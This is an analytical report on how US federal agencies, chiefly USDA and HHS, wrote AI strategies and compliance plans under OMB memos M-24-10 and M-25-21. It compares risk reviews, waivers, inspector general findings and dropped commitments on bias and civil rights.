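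The Department of Energy also plans to match oversight to risk. It argues that a "one-size-fits-all" approach would stifle innovation in some areas and be too weak in others. In deciding which systems are high-impact, the department intends to consider the consequences of failure as well as a system's importance to its mission.

The memo's scope may matter more for Energy. M-25-21 exempts AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop an AI application for agency use. Its definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors, which include most of Energy's national laboratories. The department promises in its strategy to define the research exemption precisely.

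The Department of the Interior promises standard tests for all AI systems before deployment and continuous monitoring afterwards. Each bureau will appoint an AI coordinator to assess risks, and a new AI Safety Board will coordinate work on risk, security and privacy. VA describes its AI governance as "nascent". It wants all its high-impact uses to meet the new standards, which M-25-21 already requires, but leaves out the memo's deadline.

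Privacy and security plans differ mainly in what triggers a new review:

- **GSA** requires a new security authorization when a team adds AI to an existing IT tool. After any security or privacy incident involving AI, the team must submit the use for review again.
- **Labor** has its Privacy Office review every use. Security staff test systems against deliberate attacks, and the network blocks AI tools that the department has not approved.
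- **Treasury** relies on its security, risk, data, privacy and legal officials to review high-impact uses together with the board.
- **Interior** will require a risk assessment for high-impact uses and keep sensitive data out of the training of commercial models.

GSA also promises plain-language notices of AI use and human alternatives to covered AI systems. According to Langevin, M-24-10 required public notices and, for AI that affects rights, a way to opt out, but M-25-21 requires neither. Agencies can therefore choose to keep safeguards that OMB has dropped.

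### How procedures vary in the compliance plans

The 2025 compliance plans show more clearly how agencies classify AI uses in practice. The Department of Labor uses an Impact Assessment Form, which FedScoop did not find in the previous year's plan. The form records how a use meets the high-impact requirements. Staff keep it in a secure repository and review it regularly. Langevin adds that the form assigns each use a risk category, but that the completed assessments do not appear to be public.

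The Department of Energy says in its plan that its High-Impact AI Working Group has written a checklist for classifying AI uses. Offices can apply the checklist when they plan a project, and the chief information officer's staff will ask for it when they review AI purchases. Otherwise the department depends largely on offices to report their own high-impact uses. If the owner of a use cannot carry out the minimum practices, the chief AI officer may grant a waiver or end the use.

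Transportation has a more formal process. Its Safety, Rights, and Security Review Committee (SR2) advises the department's chief data and AI officer on whether an AI use could significantly affect rights or safety, and also reports to the AI Governance Board. Staff must use a tracking system, the Transportation Use Case Knowledge Repository (TruCKR), which holds the AI inventory, high-impact decisions, waivers and plans to reduce risk. Homeland Security has written its own risk management framework, as it promised in its 2024 plan.

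FedScoop found that all but three of the 20 available plans covered waivers, though the Securities and Exchange Commission's plan only promised to develop a process. No agency said it had granted a waiver. Labor, VA, the Export-Import Bank and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency said they had found no use that needed one, while other agencies, including Homeland Security, did not say whether they had. These statements date from about six months before the April 2026 deadline, so they show little about how often agencies have used waivers since.

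### Will agency discretion fragment the safeguards?

Langevin accepts that agencies need some freedom to assess risks, since those of a medical tool differ from those of a benefits system, but she objects to letting each agency also design its own procedures for reviews and waivers. Agencies with money and technical staff can build good procedures, while others may fall behind, including some whose AI most affects poor or marginalized people. People's protection would then depend on which agency they deal with. As an example of a struggling agency, she cites the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which works in criminal justice and was still developing its waiver policy.

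Vought makes the administration's case that unnecessary requirements slow down AI that could improve services and cut costs, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected risk. He wants trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept risks, ideally those accountable for the results. These officials are likely to know more about a particular system than OMB does.

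Langevin overstates part of the change by treating the new waiver standard as more permissive than Biden's. FedScoop's quotation from the 2024 memo contains the same test, including the phrase "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". She also cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI rules. That supports her view that agencies apply such rules unevenly, but it also means the problem began before M-25-21.

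Still, her main point is sound. Vought makes a good case for stricter safeguards on riskier systems, but agencies don't each need to invent their own form and review process to apply them. OMB seems to have partly accepted this, since its Chief AI Officer Council has produced a common template for impact assessments.

### A check on practice at the Agriculture Department

In its September 2025 strategy, USDA disclosed that only 15% of stakeholders enforce risk controls, according to an internal assessment of the department's AI maturity. USDA does not explain who the stakeholders were or what counted as enforcement. The figure suggests that controls were rare, but it does not measure how many of the department's AI systems were safe.

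The USDA Office of Inspector General then examined the controls directly. Its report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published on May 12, 2026, is formally an inspection, not an audit. Inspectors worked from July 2025 to March 2026 and covered all 82 operational AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory. They used that inventory because USDA did not publish the 2025 one until January 2026. They also chose eight uses that looked likely to be high-impact and asked for evidence that the department had assessed them.

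They found that 73 of the 82 uses, or 89%, had begun operating without the required security authorization. Two of the other nine lacked required documents. The department had not carried out or documented the high-impact reviews for the eight sampled uses, where a review mattered most. The sample was too small and selective to represent all 82 uses.

USDA had met four of the seven M-25-21 requirements that the inspectors checked. It had a CAIO and had published a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory. Although it published the strategy on time, it had not updated its IT policies, written a generative AI policy or put the minimum risk management practices in place.

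The USDA Office of Inspector General attributes the failures to a decision to prioritize AI implementation over security and governance. A lack of resources, Langevin's main concern, is therefore not the only reason safeguards fail. The inspectors also could not verify that the inventory was complete, because USDA relied entirely on staff to report their own uses. Energy's process has a similar weakness, although its staff check the inventory before submitting it and screen AI purchases.

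The missing reviews also weaken the duty to stop noncompliant high-impact uses, because USDA cannot know which uses it has to stop if it has not determined which are high-impact. The inspector general's four recommendations do not include shutting down any system.

USDA agreed with all four. It planned to introduce a checklist for AI purchases by June 30, 2026, and to require the Chief AI Officer Council's impact assessment template for every AI use by September 30. By December 31, it is due to finish reviewing its IT policies and to have a process for checking the security authorization of systems that add AI.

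## How did the 2025 strategies differ from those written earlier?

The Agriculture Department (USDA) wrote one AI strategy under each memo, ten months apart and with the same Chief AI Officer, so comparing them shows most clearly what changed. The second strategy keeps most of the plans in the first but drops the promises on bias, civil rights and the environment. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made similar changes but kept more of its safeguards.

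### Strategies published under M-24-10

At least three CFO Act agencies published a strategy, or something close to one, while M-24-10 was in force. The Department of the Interior did so in September 2024. USDA's *Fiscal Year 2025–2026 AI Strategy* followed in November 2024, and HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* in January 2025.

The HHS plan is the one that may not count as an M-24-10 strategy. Its chapter on internal operations lists M-24-10 among the policies HHS follows. But M-24-10 covers only the government's own use of AI, and most of the plan concerns AI in medicine, public health and social services, much of it run by hospitals, companies and states.

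Other agencies may have published strategies too. USDA reviewed those of "peer agencies" while writing its own, though some of these may have been older than M-24-10. The Justice Department's strategy dates from 2020, and M-24-10 cites an existing Defense Department strategy on responsible AI.

President Trump ordered a review of M-24-10 two months before the strategies were due. This gave agencies that had not finished little reason to publish, which probably kept the number of published strategies low. Two before-and-after pairs can show how a strategy changed, but are too few to establish how common such changes were across 24 agencies.

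### USDA's two strategies, goal by goal

In November 2024, Secretary Tom Vilsack introduced USDA's "first comprehensive strategy" for AI. In September 2025, his successor, Brooke Rollins, described the department's second strategy in the same words. Christopher Alvares, the department's data and AI chief, called both strategies "inaugural" in his own letters.

USDA's second strategy is largely a shortened edit of its first. Both have five goals, which the first strategy covers in 11 pages, with 16 objectives and 63 specific actions. The second fits all five goals on one page, with 16 bullet points that correspond to the earlier objectives.

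| Goal | Kept in 2025 | Dropped or cut short | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and leadership (first in 2024, last in 2025) | Risk-based review of AI uses; public inventory; outside partnerships | Assistant Chief AI Officers; tracking of AI used in internal research | Nothing substantial |
| Workforce | AI Center of Excellence; hackathons; Data Science Training Program; consulting employees about AI's effects | Aim of a "diverse workforce"; job rotations; pathways into AI work | AI lessons in the 4-H youth program; virtual hiring fairs |
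| Infrastructure | AI Lab; Enterprise Data Analytics Platform; list of approved tools | Linked "incubators" in each part of the department; long-term maintenance plans | Guides to buying AI |
| Data | Data classification; protection of personal data; contract language on data ownership | Records of where data came from and how it was changed | Synthetic data |
| "Ethical, Equitable, and Responsible Use of AI", renamed "Trusted and Scalable AI" | Federal risk management framework; risk training; review of generative AI in commercial software; feedback | Commitments on bias, civil rights and the environment | Emphasis on scaling up AI |

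M-25-21 added a requirement that agencies plan for data traceability, yet USDA dropped its earlier plan to record the history of priority datasets. Its second strategy mentions traceability only once, in a bullet point about the risk management framework.

USDA's fifth goal changed most, although each of its three objectives still has a counterpart in the 2025 strategy. In 2024, USDA promised risk training with "special consideration given to mitigating bias" in models that might affect underserved communities. In 2025, it promised only risk management training. It also dropped a plan to explore "bias bounties", which would encourage users to look for and report errors or bias in its models. The 2025 strategy omits the earlier pledges to understand AI's environmental impacts and to meet the department's civil rights and sustainability commitments.

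Plans for consultation became vaguer. In 2024, the Chief AI Officer was to consult labor unions and the civil rights and diversity offices, among others. In 2025, the officer was to "engage stakeholders". USDA still promised to consult employees about how AI would affect their work.

Condensing 11 pages into one removes detail, so a missing action is weak evidence of a change of mind. The officials' letters are better evidence because they reuse whole sentences with particular words removed. In 2024, Alvares committed USDA to using AI in ways that "respect privacy, safeguard data, and minimize biases". In 2025, he kept the parts about privacy and data but removed the one about bias. Vilsack had written that USDA "has responsibly used AI for some time", and Rollins repeated the phrase without "responsibly". These cuts saved almost no space, so they were probably deliberate.

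### What USDA added

Seven of the second strategy's 12 pages describe "focus areas" for AI: university partnerships, commodity grading, forests and wildfire, agricultural stability, food production, fraud and improper payments, and loan modernization. The first strategy also discussed wildfires, crop forecasts and pests, but fraud detection, lending, timber production and analysis of foreign ownership of farmland are new priorities.

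USDA links several of these plans to President Trump's executive orders on wildfire prevention, timber production and AI education. It also cites his order on American leadership in AI, which led to M-25-21. USDA's first strategy cited President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

USDA's second strategy gives less detail than its first about how the department will manage AI, but its focus areas describe uses of AI more concretely than anything in the first. For example, USDA graders normally travel to meatpacking plants at the producer's expense, which is a barrier for small plants. Under an existing program, plants can instead send in images of ribeye cuts and get a grade the next day. Students at a hackathon with Colorado State University built AI models that could do the grading, and USDA planned to extend AI across its grading programs from fiscal 2026.

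The missing commitments on bias also matter more with the new uses. USDA wants to use AI to detect improper payments in its financial programs, which include food assistance for nearly one in eight Americans, and to spot inaccurate information in loan applications. A biased model could flag some groups of applicants more often than others, even if a person reviews every result.

USDA promises that people will review the findings, that AI will not make final loan decisions, and that any high-impact use in lending will get the tests and assessments M-25-21 requires. But it no longer makes its own commitment on bias, so applicants rely on OMB's rules for protection against it.

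### What OMB changed and what USDA chose

M-25-21 explains only part of the difference. The table separates what OMB asked for from what USDA decided.

| Change in USDA's strategy | What the memos asked for | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| No plan on equity and civil rights | M-24-10 required one in the strategy; M-25-21 does not | OMB removed the requirement, and USDA chose not to keep the plan |
| No commitments on bias | M-24-10 recommended checking data for bias, but not as part of the strategy | USDA's choice |
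| No environmental commitments | Neither memo required them in a strategy | USDA's choice, both to include them and to drop them |
| No mention of unions | M-24-10 recommended consulting unions on AI training, but not as part of the strategy | USDA's choice |
| More emphasis on adoption | M-25-21 requires strategies to make adoption a priority | OMB |
| Fraud, loans and timber | Both memos asked for the most important uses of AI | USDA's choice, partly to carry out Trump's orders |
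| Much shorter text | Neither memo set a length | USDA's choice |

M-24-10 mentioned the climate crisis as a problem that AI could help solve. USDA went further in 2024 by promising to consider AI's own effects on the environment.

On bias, USDA could have kept some of its wording, as GSA and Interior did in their 2025 strategies.

Some safeguards continued outside the strategy. *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Alvares, 2025), a separate document from October 2025, describes a "red team" of volunteers who try to get around an AI product's guardrails before its release. They have found major problems that ordinary testing missed, and USDA planned to expand the practice in fiscal 2026. USDA had promised more red-teaming in its first strategy, but the second mentions only AI testing with cybersecurity teams.

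Civil rights officials also kept their seats on USDA's AI bodies. According to the compliance plan, the Assistant Secretary for Civil Rights votes on the USDA AI Council, and the civil rights office sits on the board that reviews generative AI proposals. But the council's list of voting members no longer includes the under secretaries who run USDA's main program areas or anyone representing diversity and inclusion, all of whom were on the council in the 2024 strategy.

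USDA has not removed the old language everywhere. In May 2026, its web page on its AI strategy still described the department's approach as "ethical and equitable". The page cites Trump's 2020 order on federal AI instead of Biden's 2023 order, so USDA may have revised the page and kept the phrase.

### Does HHS follow the same pattern?

HHS released its first plan on January 10, 2025, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025). Its second strategy is dated September 30, 2025, but HHS announced it later. Carahsoft, a technology vendor that lists agency strategies, gives the date as December 4. That was a Thursday, the launch day reported in ExecutiveGov's *HHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. M-25-21 set a deadline for developing a strategy but no separate deadline for posting it, so HHS can argue that it was on time.

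The two HHS documents are harder to compare than USDA's. The first is nearly 200 pages long and covers topics from drug discovery to child welfare. The second is 20 pages long, and different officials signed it. It also covers the wider health sector, but much more briefly. It most closely matches the first plan's seven-page chapter on internal operations.

Some of HHS's changes match USDA's. In January, HHS wanted AI to improve equity and warned that it could spread bias. It also adopted the FAVES principles, under which AI should be fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. "Fair" meant that a model's results should not show prejudice or favoritism toward any person or group. In September, HHS dropped both equity and FAVES. The later document uses the term "FAIR", but this refers to the data standard described earlier, not to fair treatment.

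HHS also presents its second strategy as a new start, calling it "version 1.0". The department promises to "tear down" barriers to progress and to help "Make America Healthy Again", the slogan of Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The new strategy omits the earlier plan to assess gaps in the department's AI skills, which fits OMB's decision to drop the workforce assessment from its list.

In other respects, the USDA pattern does not hold:

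- **Governance** became more prominent. USDA moved it from first to last among its goals, while HHS made governance and risk management the first of its five pillars.
- **Civil rights** remain in HHS's plans for buying AI. Civil rights experts will help plan purchases, and contracts will include civil rights protections.
- **The AI Governance Board** is still expected to meet at least twice a year, although OMB no longer requires this.
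- **Progress measures** became more specific. HHS suggests tracking, for example, the share of high-impact uses with completed assessments and independent reviews. The earlier chapter on internal operations had no such measures.

HHS was also interested in rapid adoption under Biden. The first of its four goals in January was to speed up AI innovation and adoption, and it warned that overly strict internal rules could discourage useful projects. The Trump administration gave this aim more weight.

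### Continuity or a change of purpose?

Brookings argued in May 2025 that the new OMB memos mostly continued existing policy, and predicted that agencies' investments in AI governance would stay useful. The 2025 strategies are a fair test of this view because they came later.

The prediction was right about institutions. USDA kept its AI Council, AI Lab, Center of Excellence and risk framework. Its generative AI review board had approved over a dozen proposals by November 2024 and over two dozen by October 2025, when Alvares reported on its work in the compliance plan. HHS kept its governance board and its staff network for sharing AI expertise. Some of the impatience with red tape also predates the Trump administration's memo. In 2024, USDA wanted a list of approved tools that offices could adopt quickly, "avoiding bureaucracy and re-approvals".

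The administration presented the memos as a bigger change. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules for agencies' slow adoption of AI. Vought told agencies to write strategies that "elevate AI adoption and innovation as a priority". Young had also wanted agencies to remove barriers to AI, but she encouraged them to use it for goals such as reducing food insecurity and advancing equity. Vought emphasized economic competitiveness, national security and value for taxpayers.

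Brookings' argument holds up better for the structures that govern AI than for the purposes they serve. USDA has much the same boards and tools as before, but it no longer publicly commits to using them to look for bias or consider environmental harm. This matters to outside groups, which can no longer hold the department to those specific promises. HHS shows that an agency could prioritize adoption and still keep civil rights in its plans. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) sees greater flexibility in M-25-21, which would help explain why the two departments made different choices.

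USDA's inspector general later found failures involving AI uses that were already in operation before USDA removed the word "ethical" from its goals, so it would be wrong to conclude that USDA protected the public well until 2025 and then stopped.
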